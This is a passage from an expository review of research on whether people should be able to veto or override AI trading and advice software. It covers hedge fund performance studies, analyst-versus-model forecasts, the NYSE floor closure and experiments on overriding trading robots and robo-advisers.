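Grobys, Kolari and Niang (2022), in *Man versus machine*, come closer to answering the question because they put mixed funds in a separate group. They sorted 826 hedge funds that mainly trade American shares into discretionary, systematic, combined and AI funds, and tracked their returns from September 2006 to January 2021. According to Such Science, a science news site, the AI funds earned an average of 74 to 79 basis points a month and the discretionary funds 23 to 28. The gap of 50 to 56 basis points a month adds up to more than 6 percentage points a year.

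The funds that combined people and software did worst. Grobys and colleagues infer that mixing human and automated decisions "is inferior to relying predominantly on either human or machine decision-making", and they leave the reason to future research.

The ranking may not be reliable, however. *Artificial intelligence and hedge fund performance*, a master's thesis (Niang, 2021), used a sample of the same size over the same months and found that the systematic funds did worst. They had no statistically significant alpha in any of four risk models. The combined funds had a significant alpha in the models with more risk factors, but it disappeared after 2013, as did the discretionary funds' alpha. Until two such similar analyses agree on which group came last, the ranking is not a good reason to redesign a fund.

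Niang grouped the funds using the Preqin database, which records whether a fund's trading style is systematic, discretionary or both, and whether it uses AI. Niang put every fund that reported using AI into the AI group, whatever its trading style. That group, which performed best, could include hybrids, and even funds where a person chose every trade with AI's help. The fund with a model and a manager who rules on exceptions would count as an AI fund if it reported using AI, and as a combined fund if it left that field blank. The comparison between the two groups therefore measures the use of AI more than human involvement.

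"Combined" is also a broad label. Niang notes that it has no general definition, and that one such fund may be almost fully automated while another is close to discretionary. In the thesis's example, software opens the trades and a person chooses when to close them, so the person decides part of every trade, whereas in a hybrid people decide only the exceptions. The combined funds' returns moved almost in step with those of discretionary funds, so the two groups may have been investing in much the same way.

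In Niang's results, systematic funds did worse than discretionary ones, so removing people probably isn't what raised the AI funds' returns. Their lead is more likely to come from better forecasts, some other difference between the funds, or luck. Luck is hard to rule out because only 36 of the 826 funds were AI funds, and even fewer were operating in the early years.

### How funds get into the data

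Hedge funds choose whether to report their returns to a database, which can make a group of funds look better than it was. Suppose a firm starts four small funds with its own money. After two years, one has earned 15 percent a year and the other three have earned nothing. The firm lists only the winner, and the database adds its past returns. The four funds earned an average of 3.75 percent a year, but the database shows 15 percent. Researchers call this backfill bias. Survivorship bias has a similar effect and occurs when a database drops funds that have closed, often after losses.

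Harvey and colleagues kept funds that had closed and removed backfilled returns, which are returns from before a fund joined the database. Chuang and Kuan also kept closed funds and deleted each fund's first 12 months, but they required at least 36 months of returns, which excludes funds that failed quickly. Niang kept closed funds but did not remove backfilled returns, reasoning that the effect would be negligible in a fairly short sample. This reasoning is not very convincing, because backfilling affects a fund's first months, which make up a larger share of a short record.

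The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Niang points out that databases are partly a form of advertising, and a fund that already has as much money as it can invest doesn't need to advertise. Some of the best funds may therefore be missing from every group.

Labels can also introduce bias. Niang took them from the database as it stood in 2021 and applied them to returns going back to 2006. If a discretionary fund did well for ten years and then adopted AI in 2018, its earlier success would be credited to AI. Managers may also exaggerate their use of AI. In Research Affiliates' *New Era of Systematic Investing*, Harvey later warned of "tech-washing", which means marketing a product as using the latest AI tools when it hardly uses them.

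AI funds can look better or worse than other hedge funds depending on the database. Opalesque, a hedge fund news service, reported in 2019 that the AI funds in Preqin's database had slightly better returns for their risk than other hedge funds. In Eurekahedge, a rival database, AI funds had gained 2.77 percent for the year to the end of July, compared with 6.36 percent for hedge funds in general.

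### The lead that AI funds lost

*The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) uses a much larger sample. According to NBER's summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), it classifies 7,896 American hedge funds by their strategy descriptions. A fund counts as AI-driven only if its description mentions specific techniques for using AI to make predictions and generate trading signals. The study uses year-by-year records from 2005 to 2024, which should reduce the problem of applying today's labels to past returns.

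Before 2017, AI-driven funds earned about 50 basis points a month more than other hedge funds. In later years, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The monthly lead shrank by about 6 basis points each year. Funds that had adopted AI early lost their lead too, so weaker newcomers can't explain the decline.

This makes it less likely that the early lead came from removing human error. Most hedge funds still don't count as AI-driven, and if their managers were making costly mistakes that AI funds avoided, the AI funds should have stayed ahead. A better explanation may be that the early funds found signals few others were using, and profits shrank as more investors traded on them. But other funds could also have become more automated without mentioning AI, which would have narrowed the lead even if it did come from removing human error.

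AI funds might also do well because good firms are more likely to start them. To check this, Chen, Sialm and Xu compared AI-driven funds with "sibling" funds that the same adviser ran without AI. Siblings share an owner and often research staff, brokers and risk managers. The AI funds earned about 35 basis points a month more than their siblings, or roughly 4 percentage points a year, so the quality of the firm doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

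The comparison can't control for differences between the funds. A firm might give its AI fund its best portfolio manager, or use the fund to trade different markets. NBER also gives one figure for the siblings rather than separate figures for before and after 2017, so it is unclear whether the AI funds have kept this lead.

The comparison also doesn't show who made the decisions. If a model scores stocks and a manager approves every purchase, the fund can still count as AI-driven under this definition, because AI generated the signals. Chen, Sialm and Xu look at autonomy elsewhere in the paper. They used a language model to sort more than 116,000 regulatory filings by investment advisers into categories that range from "AI-Autonomous", where AI directly drives investment decisions, to one for filings that mention AI only as a risk. Returns for each category would be useful here, but NBER's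 summary only compares the returns of AI-driven funds with those of other funds.

The paper does provide evidence on the fear that AI will make every fund trade the same way. Among AI-driven funds, the average correlation between the returns of any two was 0.021, compared with 0.124 among other funds. To see what this means for an investor, suppose that each fund has the same volatility $\sigma$ and each pair has the correlation $\rho$. The volatility of an equal investment in $N$ funds is then

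$$\sigma_N = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{N} + \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\rho}$$

If each fund's volatility $\sigma$ is 10 percent a year, a portfolio of 50 AI funds has a volatility of about 2.0 percent, against 3.8 percent for a portfolio of 50 other funds. Gains at one AI fund were therefore more likely to offset losses at another than among the other funds.

This finding was different in the 2025 version of *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, whose abstract reported that AI funds moved together more than other funds. The newer result compares funds within the same strategy category, and *AI-driven investing*, a summary from Chen's university, the University of Melbourne, refers to risk-adjusted returns. Either choice could greatly affect the result, because AI funds are concentrated in macro strategies, and funds that trade the same markets tend to move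 together whether or not they use AI.

Even if the newer result is right, a low average correlation doesn't guarantee that the funds will behave differently in a crash. The data also end in 2024, before brokers began selling language-model agents to the public. Sury's worry that dozens of funds will rely on the same two or three models is therefore unresolved.

### Mutual funds whose holdings match a model

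Researchers can avoid fund descriptions altogether by looking at what a fund owns. Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2025), in *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, built a neural network that predicts stock returns from company accounts, 697 million news articles and other public information. They then measured how closely the holdings of 5,024 American mutual funds matched its predictions between 2002 and 2022. In simplified form, a fund's score is

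$$A = \sum_i (w_i - b_i)\,s_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of the fund in stock $i$, $b_i$ is the stock's share of the fund's benchmark index, and $s_i$ is 1 if the model favours the stock and −1 if it predicts the stock will do badly. A fund that holds 5 percent in a favoured stock when the index holds 2 percent adds 3 points to its score.

The highest-scoring tenth of funds earned 2.4 to 3.0 percentage points a year more than the lowest-scoring tenth, after adjusting for risk. Strategies based on machine learning usually trade heavily, but the high-scoring funds had low turnover and did well in both calm and turbulent markets. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that managers are good at combining machine learning with their own expertise.

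The researchers didn't observe anyone making a decision, so they couldn't confirm this interpretation, though supporters of hybrids would like it to be true. A program that takes trading costs into account would also trade less, without any human judgement. A manager who has never used machine learning can also get a high score by happening to choose the same stocks as the model. This must have happened in the early years, because high scores went with better returns even before 2010, and the design that Hu and colleagues adapted for their model dates from 2020.

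The score captures some real use of AI. Funds at firms with more AI specialists scored higher, as did a small set of funds that described themselves as AI funds. But when Hu and colleagues included both the score and the share of AI specialists in their analysis, only the score predicted returns. Hiring AI specialists may be a poor guide to how a firm invests, since they may work on marketing or customer service.

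*Generative AI and Asset Management* reports that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2 to 4 percent a year more, while other kinds of funds did not benefit. As with Mercer's survey, the fact that a fund adopted AI doesn't show whether people or software chose its trades.

### Fund returns and decision rights

Fund returns are still useful for testing extreme claims. If human decisions raised or lowered equity funds' returns by several percentage points a year, the systematic equity funds in the study by Harvey and colleagues should have been far behind or far ahead of the discretionary ones, but they were not. The choice of fund mattered much more than the choice of type. Within each of the four types, a fund at the 75th percentile had an alpha 5.9 to 10.5 percentage points higher than a fund at the 25th.

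With differences that large, a veto that added one percentage point a year to returns would take centuries to detect. The studies also can't separate the effect of a veto from other differences between funds. A firm therefore can't decide whether to let its manager reject trades based on a finding that AI funds beat discretionary funds, or that combined funds trail both.

Regulators have better information than the fund databases. A researcher with access to the British trade reports described earlier could measure what share of a fund's trades people chose, and how returns changed as that share changed. The reports would still leave out trades that people vetoed, which only the firm can record, because an order that never reaches the market produces no report.

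## Do people know things the software does not?

A person with a veto can improve a fund's trades only by having information the software lacks or by interpreting the same information better. Fund returns are too coarse to show such an advantage, but forecasts are easier to score. Analysts at banks and brokers publish target prices for stocks, usually for a year ahead. If a model forecasts the same stock's price on the same day, researchers can check a year later which forecast was closer.

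### Stock analysts against an AI analyst

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, compared analysts' forecasts from 2001 to 2018 with those of their own model, which they call an AI analyst. The model used company accounts, industry and economic data, and text from company filings, news releases and social media. They left out the analysts' forecasts so that the model's forecasts wouldn't draw on them.

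Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) describe the training in an earlier draft of the paper, in which the AI analyst predicted year-end prices instead of 12-month returns. To make forecasts for 2010, it learned from 2005 to 2009 how the public data available on each date related to later prices. It then made each forecast using data up to the day before the human analyst's forecast. The AI analyst combined a random forest and gradient boosting, which are both built from many decision trees, with a neural network for data that arrive in sequence.

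The AI analyst came closer than the human in 54.5 percent of cases, according to Maryland Smith's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024), an article from the lead author's business school. This overall score is less informative than the cases where the analysts still won, because the team wrote in the draft that they kept improving the model until they were confident it could beat the analysts.

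The analysts did better on companies with many intangible assets, such as research and brands, and on companies in financial distress. This makes sense, because accounts give a value for a factory but not for most of what a good research team knows, and distress is so rare that a model trained on five calm years has few examples to learn from. The AI did better when a company published a lot of clear information, which no analyst has time to read in full. Correcting for the analysts' biases raised their share of wins only slightly, from about 45.5 to 46.5 percent.

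Cao and colleagues then added the analysts' forecasts to the model's data. The combined model beat the AI alone in nearly 55 percent of forecasts, according to LSU's *Man, Machine, and the Future of Work* (2025), an article from a coauthor's university. It also avoided about 90 percent of the analysts' extreme errors and about 43 percent of the AI's (Maryland Smith reports 40 percent for the AI).

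The combined model used the analysts' opinions as one input among many, and training weighted them by how well they had predicted returns in the past. The study is therefore good evidence that people have useful information. No analyst approved or rejected the model's forecasts, so the study did not test whether people should have a veto.

### Why a weaker forecaster can still help

Some simple mathematics shows why these are separate questions. Suppose that neither the AI nor the analyst is consistently too high or too low. Their errors have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_H$ and a correlation of $\rho$. If the combined forecast gives the analyst a weight of $w$ and the AI the rest, the weight that makes its errors smallest is

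$$w = \frac{\sigma_A^2 - \rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_H}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_H^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_H}$$

Suppose the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the analyst's 22, with a correlation of 0.6. The best combination gives the analyst's forecast a weight of 38 percent, and its errors have a standard deviation of 18.7 points. The analyst improves the result despite being less accurate than the AI, because the two are often wrong about different stocks. The analyst's forecast adds nothing only if the correlation rises to 0.91. But if the analyst always replaces the AI's forecast with their own, the standard deviation rises to 22 points.

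These numbers are illustrative, but they come close to the published results. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the AI in the example beats the analyst 54 percent of the time, and the combination beats the AI 56 percent of the time. Combining the forecasts also reduces a little under half of the AI's errors of more than 40 points to below 40, even though the analyst in the example has no special talent for spotting disasters. The 43 percent reduction in the AI's extreme errors is therefore weak evidence that analysts foresaw those disasters and would have vetoed the right trades.

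The best weight also depends on the company. If the two standard deviations were reversed for a company with many intangible assets, the analyst's weight would rise to 62 percent. A model built from decision trees can learn such differences from past data, so no one has to specify when the analyst should get more weight.

### What language models have changed

The forecasts in this contest end in 2018, before current language models existed. The draft measured the tone of company filings partly by counting positive and negative words, and most of its inputs came from quarterly reports. Some of the analysts' apparent insight may therefore have been knowledge of recent news. A current model can read a notice cancelling an oil company's drilling licence within minutes of its publication, so public facts like that may no longer give people an advantage. What an analyst learns from visiting a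 factory or talking to customers is harder for software to get.

Recent studies suggest that analysts' written reports still contain useful information. Lv (2024), in *The Value of Information from Sell-side Analysts*, used language models to convert the text of reports into numbers, and found that these numbers explained more than 10 percent of the variation in stock returns at the time of publication. The text mattered more than the analysts' numerical forecasts. But the same news may have moved the price and shaped the report, in which case the report wouldn't have helped anyone trade.

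Lv (2025), in *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?*, deals with that problem by predicting returns over the following 12 months. A language model that read 1.2 million reports from 2000 to 2023 picked profitable portfolios, even after Lv accounted for the analysts' own numbers and other known predictors. The effect was strongest after bad news and for reports by skilled, experienced analysts. This fits the earlier finding about distressed companies and is another case in which people supply information and a model weights it. But the model may have learned some of the outcomes in training, as in the test by Sury's students.

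People seem to do better against machines when forecasting company earnings. Ye compares analysts with machines in 47 stock markets from 1985 to 2024, and finds that machines have narrowed the analysts' lead in short-term forecasts but have not overtaken them. Machines won less often after countries adopted international accounting standards, which make accounts easier to compare. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, found that clear, plentiful information favoured the AI. The findings may differ because the studies predict different things. Managers have some freedom in how they report earnings and like to meet analysts' expectations, so an analyst's forecast can influence the earnings a company reports. Cao and colleagues chose to predict prices for this reason.

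A better test would repeat the contest with a current language model, using only forecasts made after its training data end. Because the forecasts look 12 months ahead, the test would take at least a year, and newer models would probably have replaced the one tested by then.

### The closure of the New York Stock Exchange floor

A different kind of evidence comes from the Covid-19 closure of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) trading floor, which suddenly removed the human traders there. Most share trading is electronic, but floor brokers handle clients' orders in person. Designated market makers stand ready to buy and sell particular stocks, and they help run the auctions that open and close the trading day. The exchange closed the floor on March 23, 2020, and trading continued electronically.

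Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, used the closure to measure what the floor contributes. A simple comparison of the weeks before and after would be useless, because share prices had just crashed. They therefore compared the change in NYSE stocks with the change in similar stocks on Nasdaq, an exchange with no floor. This method is called difference-in-differences:

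$$\text{effect} = (N_1 - N_0) - (Q_1 - Q_0)$$

$N_0$ and $N_1$ are the averages for NYSE stocks before and after the closure, and $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ are the same averages for the Nasdaq stocks. Suppose the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, widens from 10 to 16 basis points on the NYSE and from 10 to 15 on Nasdaq. Under this method, 5 basis points of the NYSE increase count as the effect of the pandemic, which affected both exchanges, and the remaining 1 counts as the effect of losing the floor.

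Brogaard and colleagues found that the closure led to wider spreads and larger pricing errors, short-lived departures of the price from its underlying value. Pricing errors rose by 2 to 6 percent, according to *Not so fast, robots* (2023), an article from Roesch's university, the University at Buffalo. Spreads, measured as a share of the stock's price, rose by 11 percent, according to Rearick's *Human Stock Traders Still Have an Edge Over Robots at the NYSE*. Both figures predate the paper's final version. An early draft, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, found the strongest effects around the opening and closing auctions, when trading is least routine.

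The cost is small for a single trade. If the spread is 10 basis points and a buyer pays half of it, the spread adds $1,000 to a $2 million purchase, and an 11 percent wider spread adds another $110. The total could be considerable across all the trading on a large exchange.

### What the reopenings add

The NYSE brought people back in two steps, according to *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* (2020), a note from SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. About 80 floor brokers, a quarter of the total, returned on May 26, and some of the designated market makers followed on June 17. Any improvement in the three weeks between those dates can't have come from market makers being on the floor, so the two steps help to separate the groups' contributions. The reopening also tests the main result, because if people's absence worsened trading conditions, their return should improve them.

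Brogaard and colleagues conclude from the reopenings that meeting in person helps people pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. A broker might mention to a market maker that a client has more shares to sell. But the researchers inferred this explanation from prices and orders, without observing any conversations. Both groups also returned only in part, and the exchange did not choose each group's return date at random.

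The closure also left human judgement in the market. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* explains that market makers could keep working remotely, while floor brokers could not trade. Market makers could still make decisions but couldn't talk to the brokers across the floor. The study is therefore better evidence about personal contact than about whether people should approve a model's trades.

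The pandemic also makes the effect of closing the floor hard to measure. SIFMA reports that average spreads across the market widened by 53 percent, several times the estimated effect of the closure. The method assumes that NYSE and Nasdaq stocks would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Nasdaq has more technology companies, which the pandemic hurt less than airlines or oil producers, so even well-matched stocks may have behaved differently. The NYSE also closed its floor within days of deciding to do so. An exchange that had years to design its rules for fully electronic trading might have coped better without a floor, as Nasdaq does.

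### When the advantage comes from the rules

Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, studied the same closure and found that the closing auction, which sets one final price for each stock at 4:00 p.m., worked better without the floor. Ordinary traders had to send their orders by 3:50, but floor brokers could add or change orders until ten seconds before the close. The exchange published estimates of the closing price during those last minutes, but left out the brokers' orders until 3:55.

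During the closure, the average gap between the 3:55 estimate and the final price shrank by about 106 basis points, or 31 percent, compared with the change on Nasdaq. Shares already matched at that time rose from 56 to 84 percent of the final total. Both improvements disappeared after the brokers returned in May. The published version of *Vestigial Tails?* also finds that price changes in the closing auction were more likely to reverse afterwards on the NYSE than on Nasdaq, which suggests that the NYSE changes were partly mistakes.

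The floor brokers' advantage in the auction came from a rule that let them act later than everyone else. They may also have been skilled, but even an unskilled trader would value ten extra minutes. Hu and Murphy suggest that the brokers' privileges may partly subsidize firms that also work as market makers, which have to keep spreads narrow during the rest of the day. This would reconcile their results with those of Brogaard and colleagues, because trading would be cheaper before the closing auction but the auction itself would be less efficient.

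Only two days after the floor reopened, NYSE (2020) announced that the reopening had improved market quality. The exchange also has a financial interest in the floor. Hu and Murphy estimate that the brokers' special orders brought it between $52 million and $101 million in extra fees in 2018.

Neither study measures the profit of a firm that employs human traders. A narrower spread benefits everyone who buys or sells the stock, including fully automated funds, while market makers earn less on each trade. A fund could therefore pay for a skilled trader while other investors receive most of the benefit. The clearest lesson for a fund is that a person may be worth using to execute a large or awkward order, since Roesch says that clients gain when they give a floor broker some freedom in how to handle a trade. This lesson has little bearing on who should choose the stock.

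### When people have the final say

The largest body of evidence on human authority comes from outside finance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI and the two together performed. The tasks ranged from classifying images to spotting fake reviews, and the participants included doctors, students and people hired online.

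The analysis uses Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower on average.

| Combination compared with | $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
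| The better one, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better one, in creative tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better one, when that was people | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better one, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but the combination was on average worse than the better of the two alone. A company may therefore be right that its software improves its analysts' work, yet could do better using the software alone. The result depends heavily on whether the people or the AI were better to begin with. One team in the sample tested people on two tasks with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time at both. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent and the combination 69 percent. On pictures of birds, people alone scored 81 percent and the combination 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good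 at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. This is a plausible reason why the combinations did worse than the AI analyst with human forecasts added, although AI was slightly ahead of people in that contest too. People in those systems decided how much to trust the software, whereas a model learned how much to trust the human forecasts added to the AI analyst. The tasks were too different for the comparison to be conclusive. A proper test would use the same human forecasts in both approaches.

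Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference, which is discouraging for firms that hope to solve the problem with a better approval screen. Dividing the work beforehand, so that the person and the AI each do the part they are better at, looks more promising, with a $g$ of 0.22. But only three experiments tested it, and the 95 percent interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87.

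Results vary widely around the averages, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98 percent of this variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than sampling noise. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combinations, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be inflated by chance. And a firm does not always know in advance whether its people or its software will perform better.

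All the experiments predate current language models. If AI has since overtaken people on more of these tasks and the same pattern holds, giving people the final say would now cause larger losses. Vaccaro and colleagues see a case for keeping people involved when they can prevent rare but very serious errors, even if average accuracy falls. Most of the experiments measured average accuracy, so they provide little evidence about a reviewer whose main job is to stop one disastrous trade in a thousand.

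### Using what people know without a veto

Suppose a model forecasts that a stock will rise 8 percent, while the portfolio manager expects it to fall 10 percent. A manager with a veto would cancel the $2 million purchase. If the firm instead enters the manager's forecast into the model with the 38 percent weight from the earlier example, the combined forecast is a rise of about 1 percent. The software might then buy much less, or nothing once costs are included. The firm can adjust the weight as it learns how accurate the manager is.

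This works well for opinions that people give often, because the model needs many past examples to set the weight, but it works badly for the kind of fact in Meehl's broken-leg argument. If the manager expects the fall because the company has just lost its drilling licence, a combined forecast of 1 percent is absurd. The usual weight reflects the manager's ordinary opinions, and the model's past examples may not include a lost licence, so someone has to be able to stop the purchase.

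A firm can limit that power to cases where the manager can name a specific fact that the software lacks. The manager reports the cancelled licence, the system holds the order, and a second person checks the regulator's notice. If the manager only has a bad feeling about the stock, that feeling goes into the model as a forecast and does not delay the purchase.

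## Do people know when to step in?

A manager who can stop the software still has to do so at the right moment. Firms seldom reveal how their traders use this power, but in a laboratory, researchers can record every time someone starts or stops a trading program.

### Traders who could halt their own robots

Asparouhova and colleagues ran 17 trading sessions with 137 people at two Australian universities. In each session, eight people (nine in one case) traded a single stock over 15 periods of a few minutes each. At the end of every period, each share paid a dividend of $0, $0.25, $0.50 or $1.25 in experimental money, all equally likely. The average dividend was $0.50, so a share was worth $7.50 at the start, lost $0.50 in value each period and expired worthless. The traders knew this. The correct price could therefore be calculated at every moment, which is impossible for a real stock.

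Experiments of this type have produced price bubbles since the 1980s. This one added simple trading robots. A trader could launch a "maker" robot, which kept an order posted at a price the trader had chosen, or a "taker" robot, which waited for someone else to post an attractive order and then accepted it. Traders could also buy and sell by hand at any time.

| Sessions | Could traders halt a robot? | Did they have to use one? | Launches per period | Halts per period | Average gap between price and value |
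|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No robots | No robots | None | None | $1.79 |
| 7 | Yes | No | 11.2 | 9.4 | $1.72 |
| 3 | Not during a period | No | 4.7 | None | $2.09 |
| 3 | Not during a period | Yes, or pay a penalty | 8.0 | None | $1.61 |

Robots did not keep prices closer to value by a statistically significant amount, even when nobody could halt them (last column). The gap between buying and selling prices was wider with robots for the first ten periods. Only the sessions with compulsory robots had significantly more price jumps and crashes than the manual sessions.

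The odds that a trade was part of a sudden crash were about 65 percent lower if it involved an order placed by hand. But small manual orders that accepted another trader's price were associated with roughly double the odds of a sudden rise.

Traders who could halt their robots did so often, with 9.4 halts per period against 11.2 launches, or 84 percent. In their text, Asparouhova and colleagues put the share at about a third because they divide the halts by the number of orders the robots placed. In the first of these sessions, traders launched 35 robots in the opening period, although only five were running at any one time. Asparouhova and colleagues blame this frequent launching and halting for the wild prices early in the session.

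The halts were only loosely related to trouble in the market. Traders halted slightly more robots after periods in which the price had moved further from the asset's value, but the evidence for this is weak, and volatile prices made no detectable difference. The best predictor of halts was how many robots traders had launched in the previous period. Making a profit in one period did not affect whether a trader used a robot in the next, but having used one did. These figures compare whole periods, so they could miss a trader who halted a robot seconds after the price fell sharply.

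### Did stepping in pay?

Asparouhova and colleagues compared earnings with robot use for 90 of the 105 traders who had access to robots. Earnings were 1.78 higher for each extra robot launch and 1.44 lower for each extra percentage point of a trader's orders that came from robots. Traders who launched robots often but still placed many orders by hand therefore did best.

The paper gives these effects in cents, but that is probably a mistake. Earnings had a standard deviation of $70, so an effect of a cent or two would be nearly impossible to detect among 90 people. If the unit is experimental dollars, ten more launches were associated with earning about $18 more, and a share of robot orders ten percentage points higher was associated with earning about $14 less. Average earnings were $248.

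The traders chose how to use their robots, and a skilled trader may know both when to launch one and how to trade without it, so the regression does not establish that people should keep some control. It also explains little of the variation in earnings (its adjusted R² is 0.09), and neither measure was significantly correlated with earnings on its own.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups can't solve the problem of self-selection here, as it normally would. The shares pay the same dividends whoever owns them, so one trader can earn more only if another earns less. Average earnings are therefore the same in every group, apart from luck with the dividends, whether or not the right to halt is useful.

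Asparouhova, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *For Better or For Worse*, avoided this limitation by giving participants a reason to trade, since they started with different holdings and could all gain by diversifying. Each robot calculated how much its owner would value one more share and never traded at a worse price. Nobody could stop a robot after launching it. The group realised 55 percent of the possible gains when trading by hand and 84 percent when robots were available. The worst third of manual traders rose from 5 percent to 74 percent.

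These traders lost little by giving up the right to halt their robots, because the robots kept recalculating the correct value and could not make a losing trade. In the stock experiment, a robot kept using the price its owner had typed in, even if the market price had changed. Real trading models update their estimates but can still be badly wrong, so a firm can't assume that either result applies to its own models.

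### Approving advice or overriding a default

A robo-adviser, a service that chooses and adjusts a portfolio by algorithm, may require the customer to carry out each recommendation, or it may act unless the customer overrides it. In *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026) tested both forms of control over ten weeks with 742 people in Britain. Each participant had £50 of experimental money, and the researchers paid 100 randomly chosen participants the final value of their portfolios.

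Each week, the market was randomly assigned one of three equally likely states. A cash-like asset lost 10 percent in all of them. Two risky assets each paid 2.8 times the investment in one state and lost 90 percent in the other two. Since the researchers set the odds and had measured each person's attitude to risk, they could calculate the best portfolio for that person. They then worked out what guaranteed sum would be worth as much to the person as that portfolio, and did the same for the portfolio the person held. The difference between the two sums is the loss in the table, and it doesn't depend on how lucky the person was.

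| Arrangement | Average loss from poor choices | Adjusted the portfolio in the right direction | Held only the cash-like asset at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | £10.00 | 19% of weeks | 39% |
| Algorithm recommends, person must act | £5.37 | 40% of weeks | 25% |
| Algorithm acts, person may override | £2.55 | 90% of weeks | 0.4% |

The recommendations were equally good in the last two rows, so having to act on them themselves cost people an average of £2.82, or nearly 6 percent of their money. Many people probably just didn't get round to following the advice, rather than rejecting it. A broker that requires approval for every trade should expect some of the same loss, even among customers who agree with the software.

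The remaining £2.55 is the cost of overrides, because anyone who always left the algorithm alone would have lost nothing by this measure. People strayed further from the algorithm's portfolio after weeks in which every risky asset had fallen. Those weeks didn't help predict what came next, since the researchers drew each state independently of the last. In the group that only received recommendations, bad weeks had no significant effect.

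Some overrides were easier to excuse. In the last four weeks, people could buy a fourth asset that gained 20 percent in two states and lost 64 percent in the third. It beat each of the other assets in two of the three states, and one participant emailed the researchers to say it was clearly the best choice. But a mixture of 40 percent in the cash-like asset and 30 percent in each of the original risky ones did better in every state, gaining 23 percent in the same two and losing 58 percent in the third. The participant had drawn the wrong conclusion from a true observation, and a reviewer who can give a reason for a veto may be making the same kind of mistake.

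This algorithm used the exact odds, and no company in the experiment could lose a drilling licence, so the experiment's design made every departure from the algorithm's portfolio a mistake. Lambrecht and colleagues measured the harm from unnecessary overrides, but their experiment had no real emergencies in which an override could have helped.

The cost of asking for approval looks much smaller in a study of real savings. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2026) followed French employee savings plans in which a robo-adviser alerts investors when their portfolio drifts too far from its target. Investors can ignore the alerts. Those who subscribed paid more attention, stayed closer to their targets and earned higher returns. Automatic adjustment would have earned them only slightly more.

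The results differ partly because the assets differ. In the experiment, a holding could nearly triple or almost vanish in a week, so a neglected portfolio soon became a bad one. A savings plan usually drifts slowly, so an investor who answers an alert a few weeks late may lose very little.

The French investors also chose to sign up. The data cover more than 18,000 subscribers at 770 firms from 2016 to 2021, according to *Do robots make us better investors?*, a summary from the Toulouse School of Economics. Bianchi and Brière compare the subscribers with employees who looked at the service but didn't subscribe, which reduces self-selection bias but doesn't remove it. Brière also works at the research institute of Amundi, an asset manager. *Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?*, a follow-up by Bianchi and Brière (2026), reports that investors differ in how readily they follow the robot.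 The cost, though small on average, could therefore be large for people who ignore their alerts.

### Losing trust in software that is usually right

People who override an algorithm after a bad week are reacting to its errors, a behavior psychologists have studied in other settings. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which people could tie their pay either to an algorithm's forecasts or to a person's, often their own. Participants who had seen the algorithm forecast, and err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

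"Overcoming Algorithm Aversion" (2018) reported that participants chose an imperfect algorithm more often if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the rules allowed only very small changes, and that their forecasts were more accurate as a result. A brokerage or fund could apply this by letting a manager change the size of an order by up to 10 percent. The manager might then accept a model they would otherwise refuse, and a bad adjustment could do only limited harm. But the same limit would prevent the manager from cancelling an order to buy shares in a company that had just lost its licence.

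Control doesn't always make people more willing to take part. In a ten-week study by Lambrecht and colleagues, about 80 percent of the people invited signed up, whether they expected no algorithm, one that gave advice, or one they could override.

*Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2023) measures how much the right to override appeals to people and what it costs them. In 2020, 409 people, mostly students at the University of Pisa, traded three artificial stocks three times a day for three weeks. Each stock was in either a good state, with a 70 percent chance of rising, or a bad state, with a 30 percent chance. A stock stayed in the same state from one round to the next 80 percent of the time, so one that had just risen was usually worth holding.

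Participants spent one week trading alone and another with an algorithm that made the decisions in every second round. Some had an optimal algorithm, which held a stock if it was probably in the good state and otherwise sold it. Others had one that did nothing, so it only kept them from trading. Roughly half of each group could override the algorithm. In the third week, everyone chose whether to keep the algorithm.

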